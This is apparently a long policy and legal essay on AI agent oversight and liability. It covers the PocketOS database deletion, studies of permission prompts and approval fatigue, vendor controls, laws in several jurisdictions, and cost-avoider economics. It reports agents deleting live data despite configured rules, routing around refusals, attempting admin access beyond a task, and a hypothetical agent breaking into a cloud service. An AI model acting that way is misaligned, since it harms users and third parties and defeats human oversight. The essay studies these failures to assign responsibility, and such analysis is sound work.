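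When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it generated a list of the safety rules it had broken. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, though Crane treats it as a confession. The more useful fact is that he had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration and they did not prevent the deletion. He concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Singapore's authorities later gave users a similar warning about chat instructions.

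### Who could have prevented it

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the system and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. The EU's AI Act would similarly treat Anysphere as provider of the agent, Anthropic as provider of the model and PocketOS as deployer. Railway would have no role under the Act, because it only ran a service that the agent called.

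| Party | What it could limit beforehand | What it could see | What it could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | How readily the model takes destructive steps without asking | Requests to the model, but little of the system around them | Nothing |
| Anysphere, the vendor | Which commands run without a person's approval | The agent's commands, to the extent that Cursor reports them back | Nothing held at Railway |
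| Railway, the cloud host | What a key can do, and how soon a deletion takes effect | A valid request with a valid key | The whole deletion, from its own copies |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Which keys the agent could reach, and where the firm kept backups | The agent's steps, if somebody was watching | Part of the loss, by hand and from an old backup |
| The car rental companies | Whether they kept their own list of bookings | Nothing until the records were missing | Some bookings, by hand |
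| The drivers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Railway had already built the best safeguard, a delay on deletions. The delay would have protected PocketOS whether the fault lay with the model, Cursor or an employee, and it now protects every Railway customer. A rule that covers only providers and deployers would leave out Railway, the company best able to reverse the damage.

PocketOS could also have done more, although the two sides disagree about how much. Crane complains that every Railway key gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS's key had the widest of several levels of access, and that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower keys he describes reach fewer projects or environments, and a key that worked only in staging would have protected the live database. But PocketOS had created this key to manage its customers'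 web addresses, which probably required access to the live system. Apart from a scheme for outside apps, Railway's levels seem to limit where a key works more than what its holder can do there.

Backups are a simpler matter. Crane objects to calling a copy a "backup" if it disappears with the original, but he also quotes the sentence in Railway's documentation that warns of this. A firm holding the only records of other companies' bookings could fairly be expected to keep a recent copy somewhere else. The rental companies had no say in any of this, and their Saturday was disrupted.

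Cursor might also have asked for permission first. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Cursor's documentation promises human approval for every action through third-party tools unless the user has exempted the tool. The article assumes that PocketOS had switched such protections off. Crane does not confirm this in his post, and mentions only that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands. A prompt would have helped only if the person reading it had realised that the volume held live data.

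### How people answer when an agent asks

That difficulty is common. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a user is asked to approve may not contain the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved users who had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

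The largest published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most prompts concern harmless commands. So Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

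Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier that checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused just six of the 116 commands it missed, so having a person review everything the classifier let through would have caught only those six.

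Anthropic published these results as it made the classifier the default for most Claude Code subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, and the owner of a real database might read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between testers, if those who got through fifty prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Even Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its testers did badly at that kind of review.

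People did better, though still not well, in a smaller, preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). One group of 34 participants approved or refused each action, including seven per person that went beyond the task. They approved 96 of those 238 actions, about 40%. A second group, using a more automatic permission mode, approved 46%. People may notice more when they have fewer prompts to answer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

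A third group wrote rules for the agent in advance. In the first round of the experiment, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 of the 94 people in that round had written rules, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more. When the rules referred an overreaching action back to the person who wrote them, that person approved it two times in three. This doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient, because the rules determined which actions came back. The results are still a warning to vendors who offer a blank settings page and call it user control. A spending cap is easy to set correctly, but writing a general policy for an agent takes foresight that most people don't have.

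Repeated approval is also a weak sign of what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver, and cautions against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a request for the same decision in future. Courts should be just as careful about inferring from repeated approvals that a user gave an agent implied authority. If Marta had clicked "allow" on sixty prompts in a week without reading them, her clicks would be weak evidence of implied authority, at least in a dispute between her and the vendor that designed the prompts.

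According to the study, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so refusing once may not be enough. Claude Code's automatic mode deals with this by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks are a reasonable sign that something is wrong, but the decision then goes back to a person who may be tired by that point.

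In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the vendors Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The document also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary.

### Watching and interrupting

A user can instead let an agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that people do this more as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent stops or the user steps in.

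Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but users don't necessarily interrupt to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more steering. The figures show that these users remain involved, but not whether they would notice a dangerous step in time.

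The same study sampled 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper limit because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes detected people who weren't there. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67%) than for the simplest (87%), which is the opposite of what is needed if complex tasks carry more risk. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. The deletion at PocketOS would have counted as irreversible under Railway's old rules.

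These numbers also show how little a model developer can see. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. It may see that an agent is trying to delete something without knowing what happened five steps earlier or whether a person later approves the action.

Some evidence from outside programming suggests that supervision helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents that operate ordinary screens, using interfaces designed to manipulate people, such as by hiding terms or preselecting options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But supervising was tiring and narrowed their attention, because they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen at once. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. One wanted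 it to highlight the important terms instead of showing its reasoning at length.

This sort of supervision depends on how fast the agent acts. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An attentive user might have saved some of those files, but nobody could have read the PocketOS agent's command, understood it and intervened in nine seconds.

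### What vendors give people to work with

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues checked which controls and records vendors document for thirty general-purpose agents publicly available at the end of 2025. They started from 95 candidates and chose agents that were popular or came from major companies. Thirteen are business platforms, twelve are chat products and five mainly operate a browser or device. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each from public documents, websites and demonstrations.

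| What the public documentation shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No stop control, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
| A detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Only a summary of the reasoning | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| No guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
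| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

The researchers did not test the agents, so the table counts documented features. An agent may have a stop button that its documentation omits, or one that works badly. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Some products will have changed in the year since.

Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not just one. Perplexity's Comet, the browser in Amazon's lawsuit, offered users no easy way to step in between giving an instruction and seeing the result, whereas ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at checkout. The researchers found no documented way to stop HubSpot's agents, even though customers can let them run without approval.

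Businesses get even less safety information than consumers. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries have no public information. The share without it is 66% for business platforms and 44% for chat products. Several platforms provide optional guardrails and leave customers to set them up. A firm like PocketOS therefore has a deployer's responsibilities without much of the information it needs to choose a product carefully.

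### Individuals, firms and vendors

The evidence supports asking individuals to make a few meaningful decisions. Claude Code users approve nearly every individual command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, not safety, but they show that people read a plan, which states in ordinary language what is about to happen. A household user would probably judge "pay €280 for a grandfather clock" better than a programmer judges a line of code, since the question includes both the price and the object, though this is a guess because most of the figures come from programmers.

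A small firm gets much the same product as an individual, but it also holds other people's data. The precautions PocketOS could reasonably have taken concerned its keys and backups, which it controlled. This is only one case, and firms that avoided such an accident don't appear in the news. Still, the case doesn't support the idea that a firm of this size oversees a running agent better than a careful private user does.

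Large firms have an extra layer of control. Claude Code lets administrators set the default mode for a whole organisation, switch off the automatic mode, and add prohibitions that no employee's request can override. Garner Health, a company with 550 employees, used these settings to put all its staff in the automatic mode. An administrator can therefore take the time to make a decision once, which individuals would otherwise have to make repeatedly in the middle of other work. The settings apply only to tools the company knows about, and surveys of unapproved AI use suggest there will be others.

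Vendors and hosts can change how a product behaves for everyone. Railway added its delay within days of the deletion. When someone asked one of Anthropic's own agents to set up read-only access to billing, the company's classifier stopped the agent from taking full administrative control of a cloud account. But a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands can't replace a way to reverse them. So far, most of the evidence about these safeguards comes from the companies that sell them.

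The largest gap concerns ordinary users. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend the automatic mode to most of its Claude apps, but its published tests cover only coding. None of these studies compares private people with trained staff doing the same supervision, so they don't measure how much better a deployer's appointed overseer would do than Marta or Alice. They also don't count how often people reverse what an agent has done.

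Even the best way to measure attention is unsettled. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that a short exchange with an agent can mean that the user was inattentive or that they gave good instructions, and click logs don't show which. Its controlled experiment therefore tracks people's gaze and bodily responses while they program with an agent. The experiment also includes failures that don't show on the screen, to see who looks for them.

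## How other jurisdictions classify the same people

The EU's AI Act bases a deployer's duties on whether someone has authority over an AI system and uses it professionally. Other governments look at the kind of decision the AI influences, the intention behind its use, a business's dealings with consumers, or whether someone supplies AI to others. Moving abroad would therefore change the legal duties of Marta, who resells chairs, Hugo, who answers his employer's customers with a private agent, the three people at Velling, and Alice, who has a household assistant, even if they kept the same control over the same software.

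### Colorado and the type of decision

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact, although those with fewer than fifty full-time employees were exempt from these additional duties under certain conditions. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI sued in April to block it. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until the state had written detailed rules or amended it.

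On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the Colorado AI Act, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). The act covers the technology when someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

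This test does not depend on how freely an agent acts or who can stop it. Marta would have no duties under the Colorado act, because selling a chair is not a consequential decision. Someone who owns a single flat in Denver and has an agent choose the tenant probably would, since renting out property is normally a business and housing is on the act's list. The EU's list of sensitive uses does not include private tenancies.

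Deployers in Colorado must post a clear notice that they use covered technology, and must explain any adverse decision to the person concerned within thirty days. That person can ask which system the deployer used and who developed it. A rejected hotel applicant could therefore learn that Velling exists, which few of the 30,000 people its agent ranks each year would otherwise know. People can also correct certain personal data and request human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer must train its reviewers, who may not simply default to the system's output, so a manager who approves fifty-five rejections in two seconds would not meet the requirement.

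Colorado would classify Velling as a developer. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, the term includes companies that sell a covered tool or modify one so that it becomes covered. Velling would have to tell its hotels the agent's purpose, the categories of data it was trained on, its known limits, and how to monitor it and review its results. That is far less than the conformity assessment and quality management system that the EU will require.

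The act also voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own violations of discrimination law, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. A cap on damages is not an indemnity, so this rule may not affect a term that limits each hotel's claim against Velling to a year's fees. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must generally give a company sixty days to fix a problem. Victims of discrimination can still sue under older laws, with fault divided according to each company's responsibility.

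The new act has no exemption for small businesses. This burdens them less than it seems to, because the old exemption mainly spared them risk programmes and impact assessments, which no deployer now has to carry out. Even a three-person firm can post a notice and send a letter. Human review is harder for an employer whose only manager made the original decision, but the words "commercially reasonable" give that employer some flexibility.

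A couple who use a screening agent to choose a childminder are probably not "doing business", so the Colorado act would not cover them, and they would probably be exempt in the EU too. The two laws differ more over employees. If a recruiter secretly ranks applicants with a personal agent, the company is the one doing business in Colorado, so the recruiter is unlikely to be a deployer. It is unclear whether a company "deploys" a tool that it has forbidden. The applicants count as consumers with a right to notice, but the company can't notify them of an agent it doesn't know about.

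### Texas and the question of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a deployer as "a person who deploys an artificial intelligence system for use in this state". The definition requires neither a professional purpose nor a particular type of decision, so on its wording even Alice could be a deployer. The act separately defines a consumer as a resident acting only in an individual or household context. This suggests that legislators thought of consumers and deployers as different people, but they did not write a household exemption into the definition of deployer.

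The gap matters little because the act mostly prohibits intentional misuse. For example, it bans deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies to government agencies and in health care, not to ordinary businesses. Alice never intended her agent to break into a cloud company, so classing her as a deployer would not make her liable under this act.

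The Texas law also would not help the applicants whom Velling's agent ranks, because a discriminatory effect is not enough by itself to prove intent. If a model update led the agent to mark down older applicants, neither Velling nor its hotels would have broken this law, although federal discrimination law would still apply. An intent test protects people who could not have known what their agent would do, but it also protects a company that could have found out and never checked.

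### California removes a defence

California's AB 316, also in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm, regardless of whether they are a provider, deployer or user. It prevents them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how blame is divided between the parties).

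The statute has no exemption for private use. If Alice were sued in California by the strangers whose documents leaked, she could not defend herself by saying the agent had acted on its own. She could still argue that she had told it to ask first, and that nobody would expect booking a class to end in a break-in. This defense relies on the same facts as the barred one, but it requires a court to compare what Alice, Company Y and the model developer each did.

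AB 316 therefore changes little for a careful user. It matters more to companies that want to present their software as a separate actor, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, and to companies in a supply chain, which can no longer all blame the agent, though they can still blame each other. Baker McKenzie expects the ordinary rules on product defects, component parts and failures to warn to be significant in such cases.

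The statute does not create liability, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway, the victims could lose without any defendant relying on the agent's autonomy.

### Federal law and the proposals in Congress

No federal statute gives a general definition of an AI deployer. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those a company commits through an agent, but this power does not cover Alice's private errands. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a contract rule similar to the state laws that would bind Marta to her agent's sales. A contract made by an electronic agent can be valid if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and courts have to decide when an action meets that test.

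The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts doubt existing law achieves this. One obstacle is that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. It is also unclear whether the developer of a model or the business using it should be held responsible for an agent's conduct. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears a gap like the one in Alice's case, where an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it and nobody is liable.

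The US executive branch has acted mainly against people who misuse agents and companies that hide incidents. A June 2026 executive order directs the Department of Justice to prioritise cases against criminals who use agents to access data unlawfully. On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Neither measure settles who owes compensation, a question that PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described as wide open.

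Three proposals in Congress would put more responsibility on suppliers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act covers agents that serve consumers. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), it would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning it must put the user's interests first.

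In Alice's case, the Hawley and Murphy bill would require the strangers to show that the developer had not reasonably limited the model's hacking ability, which they would struggle to prove without access to the developer's tests. Trahan's draft would not require them to show this. Warner's would mainly protect Alice, although its summary also mentions privacy and security risks to the services an agent uses, which could help Z, the cloud company. According to these summaries, none of the proposals would put duties on private users. Whether Company Y or Velling would count as a developer would depend on the final wording. Congress had passed none of the three by October.

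### The United Kingdom and the business behind the agent

The United Kingdom has no general legal definition of an AI provider, deployer or user. Each regulator applies the law it already enforces. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued this joint statement on 30 October. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) added what the four regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market.

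In consumer law, responsibility depends mainly on which business is dealing with the consumer. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance published on 9 March, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as placing legal responsibility on the business that deploys the agent, not the company that trained the underlying model.

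The CMA's guidance gives Marta more to do than the AI Act does. The CMA expects a business to test its agent, monitor its performance, correct problems quickly, and have someone with appropriate experience regularly review what it tells customers. If Marta sold her chairs from Leeds, she would have to do that review herself. The guidance explains existing law and does not create a separate duty to supervise agents. But if her agent described a reproduction as an antique, never having read its messages would put her in a worse position. The AI Act doesn't currently require her to check an agent like this, although EU consumer law would also hold her responsible for the description.

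The CMA wants a person to check actively that the agent is making correct decisions. This is demanding, because people check badly when they have to approve one action after another. The CMA's advice to review exchanges regularly is more realistic for a sole trader, who could read twenty conversations on a Sunday evening and change the agent's instructions if several contained the same mistake.

A company that sells a personal agent directly to the public is the business responsible under consumer law. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United Kingdom on 24 November. The same day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limits at sign-up and during use, and make it easy for customers to control what the agent may access and how independently it may act. Their terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. The CMA would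 probably object to a clause like Company Y's, which made Alice responsible for everything her agent did. Meta changed its terms after discussions with the CMA, which is still reviewing the product.

Consumers, by contrast, receive only advice. The CMA encourages them to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and the CMA and ICO suggest that they can start with the most limited mode. The advice also includes checking whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. The regulators let the customer decide how much autonomy to give the agent and make the supplier responsible for explaining the choice. This division is sensible if the settings actually limit what the agent can do.

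Guidance for comparison services would help reveal the choices that Marta could not see in her log. The CMA says that if an agent recommends deals, the business should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results, and any links with suppliers. Marta's vendor would then have to tell her if it preferred sellers who paid commission. But CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of UK consumer law to agents that also make the purchase "uncertain and untested".

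The FCA looks at what the agent does. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could fall under financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments and make investment decisions for consumers. A vendor that let Marta's agent borrow money to buy more chairs could fall under those rules, even if it considered itself a software company.

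None of this would change Hugo's position much. His employer would be responsible for his emails under the ordinary rules on employers' liability and data protection. Velling sells to hotels, so consumer law would barely affect it, and the people its agent rejects would have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law.

### South Korea, China and the supply of AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places most duties on those who supply AI. An "AI business operator" either develops AI and provides it, or uses somebody else's AI to offer a product or service. A "user" receives that product or service. An "affected person" is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights the product or service significantly affects. Operators must tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. If the AI is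 high-impact, a category that includes hiring decisions, they must also manage its risks, provide human oversight and keep records of what they have done.

In South Korea, a professional purpose does not turn a user into an operator. Velling would be an operator because it offers a service built on another company's model. A hotel that bought Velling's recruitment agent would be receiving a service, so on the natural reading it would be a user, like Alice. Els, who ranked sixty applicants with a general office agent, would also be a user, although in the EU she is at least a deployer and possibly a provider.

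Marta would probably remain a user all year, rather than unknowingly crossing a legal line in June. The only doubt is whether she offers buyers an AI service when her agent haggles with them, as a company does when it gives its customers a chatbot. That seems unlikely for someone whose business is selling chairs.

The Korean act puts the duty to build logs, warnings and stop buttons on companies that can build them. Its weakness is that it does not require the hotel manager to open the applications that the agent ranked low, which the manager could do and Velling cannot. People affected by a result should be able to get an explanation of the main criteria behind it, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

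China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, also classify people first by whether they supply a service. A provider is an organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, including through an API, and a user is one that uses them to generate content. The measures apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a firm that only uses AI internally. It is uncertain whether Velling serves "the public" when it sells to a hundred hotels.

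Chinese providers are responsible for the content their services generate and for the personal data they handle. If they discover that someone is using a service for illegal activity, they must act, for instance by warning the user or restricting the service, then keep records and report it to the authorities. Oversight therefore falls to the company that can see what its users are doing. But this also makes companies police private people for the state, which is a large drawback if the aim is to catch an occasional runaway agent.

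Since 1 September 2025, China has required people who post AI-generated content on online platforms, including private users, to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The EU rejected such a duty for private users, so a person who posts a deep fake of a neighbour would have to label it in Shanghai but probably not in Lisbon. The duty is easy to meet because the platform supplies the tool. The Chinese rule is good evidence that a law can impose duties on private users without regulating them like companies.

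These rules concern content, so they cover only part of what agents do. The messages Marta's agent sends to buyers are generated text, but paying for a chair or deleting a database generates no content. A Chinese provider's duties for illegal content would not determine who should have noticed a lawful but unwanted purchase.

### Voluntary guidance in Japan and Singapore

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, use categories close to the EU's. AI developers build AI systems, AI providers incorporate them into products and services, and AI business users rely on them in their work. The guidelines put people who use AI outside business in a separate group and set no tasks for them. Marta would become a business user in the summer, Velling would be a provider, and Alice would have no tasks.

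The guidelines are voluntary, however, so the exact day on which Marta changes category matters less. They ask business users to stay within the uses their provider intended and to keep human judgement involved, but ignoring them is not in itself an offence. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 is formally binding but has no penalties. It requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures and asks ordinary citizens such as Alice only to try to deepen their understanding of AI.

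IMDA launched Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and later updated it to version 1.5. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four pillars are limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

Despite its name, the last pillar makes the organisation responsible for most of the work. It separates people who interact with an agent, such as a bank's customers, from employees who make one part of their daily work. Customers need to know what the agent can do, how it uses their data and how to reach a human. Employees also need training on how agents fail and when to intervene, and they should keep the basic skills needed to notice a mistake. A company that approved Hugo's agent should therefore prepare him to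 supervise it. The Spanish data protection authority made much the same point about assigning responsibility to staff.

This pillar works well when an organisation stands between the agent and its user. Alice has no employer to train her, and Company Y sells her the agent without deploying it in the framework's usual sense. Y could and should still follow the advice for customers, but Alice has mostly the November safety tips to rely on. Marta's position is also unclear, because the framework is written for organisations, and under the definitions in Singapore's liability paper an individual who uses an agent professionally can still be an end user.

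### Where the four people stand

Hugo is the hardest of the four to classify, because most of these rules define businesses, suppliers and users without mentioning employees. If his company had approved the agent, it would be the responsible party in almost every jurisdiction that has one. His column below therefore assumes that the company had banned the agent. The entries cover rules on AI, except in the United Kingdom, where mostly general consumer and data protection law applies. Colorado's act applies from January 2027.

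| Jurisdiction | Marta, who resells chairs | Hugo, using a banned agent at work | Velling, which sells a recruitment agent | Alice, at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Deployer once her gain is regular | Uncertain: arguably Hugo is the deployer | Provider | Exempt from deployer duties |
| Colorado | No duties, since chairs are not a covered decision | No duties for boiler emails; uncertain who is the deployer if the agent ranks applicants | Developer; its hotel customers are deployers | No duties |
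| Texas | Deployer on the wording, but only bans on intentional misuse matter | Uncertain: Hugo or the company, with the same bans | Developer, with the same bans | Uncertain: the wording seems to include her, with the same bans |
| California (AB 316) | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy if sued | Neither he nor the company can use that defence if sued over the agent | Cannot use that defence | Cannot use that defence |
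| United Kingdom | Trader, responsible for the agent as for an employee | The company very probably answers for him | Largely outside consumer law; data protection law may apply | No duty to supervise, only advice |
| South Korea | Probably a user; uncertain because the agent deals with buyers | Probably a user | AI business operator, with high-impact duties | User |
| China | User, who must label generated content she posts publicly | Probably a user; the company's position is uncertain | Uncertain: a provider if hotels count as the public | User, with the same labelling duty |
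| Japan | AI business user, under voluntary guidance | Uncertain: the guidance is aimed at the company | AI provider, under voluntary guidance | Outside the guidance |
| Singapore | Uncertain: a one-person business, but perhaps only an end user | Uncertain: the framework assumes that the organisation chose the agent | Uncertain: the framework is aimed mainly at the hotels that deploy the agent | End user, with safety advice |

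## Which rule puts oversight on those able to exercise it

However the law classifies them, Marta, Hugo, Alice and the hotel managers who buy Velling's agent all chose to use an agent, gave it a task and could have switched it off. But none of them could test how often it disregards instructions, change the model behind it or watch it all day.

The four cases differ in who else could have helped. Marta's vendor supplied a spending limit, a log and a stop button. Hugo's employer could have blocked the agent at its mail server. The hotels rely on Velling for the scores, and Velling is a tiny customer of the model developer it relies on. Company Y could have found out what its agent does when Alice is asleep. The cases also differ in who was at risk. Marta mostly risked her own money, but Hugo exposed other people's bank details, and Alice's agent harmed people who had never heard of her.

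### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed, according to FindLaw's summary, that accident law should both do justice and keep down the combined cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration. Responsibility should therefore usually go to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this into a test for courts. The court asks who was in the best position to work out which precautions were worth their cost and act on the answer, and does not have to do that calculation itself.

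An agent's user often lacks the ability to act on a risk. Alice could have worked out that an unattended agent was risky, but she could do little about it except stay up until midnight or book the class herself. Company Y could have made the agent stop whenever she did not reply.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, when often both have to contribute. In his model, the injurer spends *x* on care, the victim spends *y*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x, y)*, falls as either spends more. If an accident costs *h*, the best outcome minimizes *x* + *y* + *p(x, y)h*. An injurer who must always pay in full has good reason to be careful, but the victim then has none and spends nothing. If careless victims lose their compensation, both take the right amount of care. A vendor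 and a user who loses money are in the same position as the injurer and victim.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell also separates how carefully people do something from how often they do it. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, Marta's agent makes one mistake in 500 deals, which costs a stranger €200. The expected harm is then 40 cents per deal. Under a negligence rule, neither Marta nor the vendor pays for it, because neither was careless, so the agent makes more deals than it would if the price covered the harm. If the vendor had to pay regardless of fault, it could raise its price to cover the cost. But it would have to charge per deal to give Marta a reason to make fewer deals, because a flat subscription would spread the cost over all users.

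Courts also struggle to apply negligence law to precautions they cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. It is just as hard to establish how attentively someone watched an agent, but much easier to prove whether the agent had a spending limit.

Liability works less well against people who cannot pay for the harm they cause, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. If Velling has €50,000 in the bank and a one-in-ten chance each year of causing €500,000 of harm, the expected harm is €50,000 a year. But Velling can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is €5,000. A €10,000 precaution that removes the risk would benefit society, but it would cost Velling more than it expects to lose without it. This is a good reason to impose some duties in advance, or to require insurance, instead of relying on lawsuits.

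### What a spending limit costs

An imaginary vendor with 100,000 private users illustrates the difference between a precaution that the vendor takes once and one that every user repeats. Each year, one user in a hundred loses an average of €500 to an unwanted purchase.

The vendor could ship the agent with a monthly spending limit that users are free to raise. Building and maintaining the limit costs €60,000 in the first year. A fifth of users spend three minutes raising it, which comes to €12,000 in total at €12 an hour. The limit cuts the average loss to €100. Alternatively, every user could read the log for five minutes a week, or more than four hours a year, which would prevent half of the losses.

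| | Cost of the precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Default limit set by the vendor | €72,000 | €100,000 | €172,000 |
| Weekly check by every user | €5,200,000 | €250,000 | €5,450,000 |

The weekly check costs more than ten times the losses it is meant to prevent. The general reason, according to *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that a company makes a design change once, while users would have to take care every time they used the product.

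In the example, each user's expected loss without a limit is €5 a year, so halving it is worth €2.50, or about twelve minutes of the user's time. A small duty to check the card statement for a minute a month would therefore be reasonable if it halved the loss, but a duty to watch the agent work would not.

With these invented figures, the limit saves more than it costs only above roughly 15,500 users. A vendor with 2,000 would do better to let the card company set the limit. A spending limit also protects only money. It would not have kept Hugo's agent from sending out the wrong file, and when the possible harm to other people is large, it is worth taking more of a user's time.

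### Seven rules and four cases

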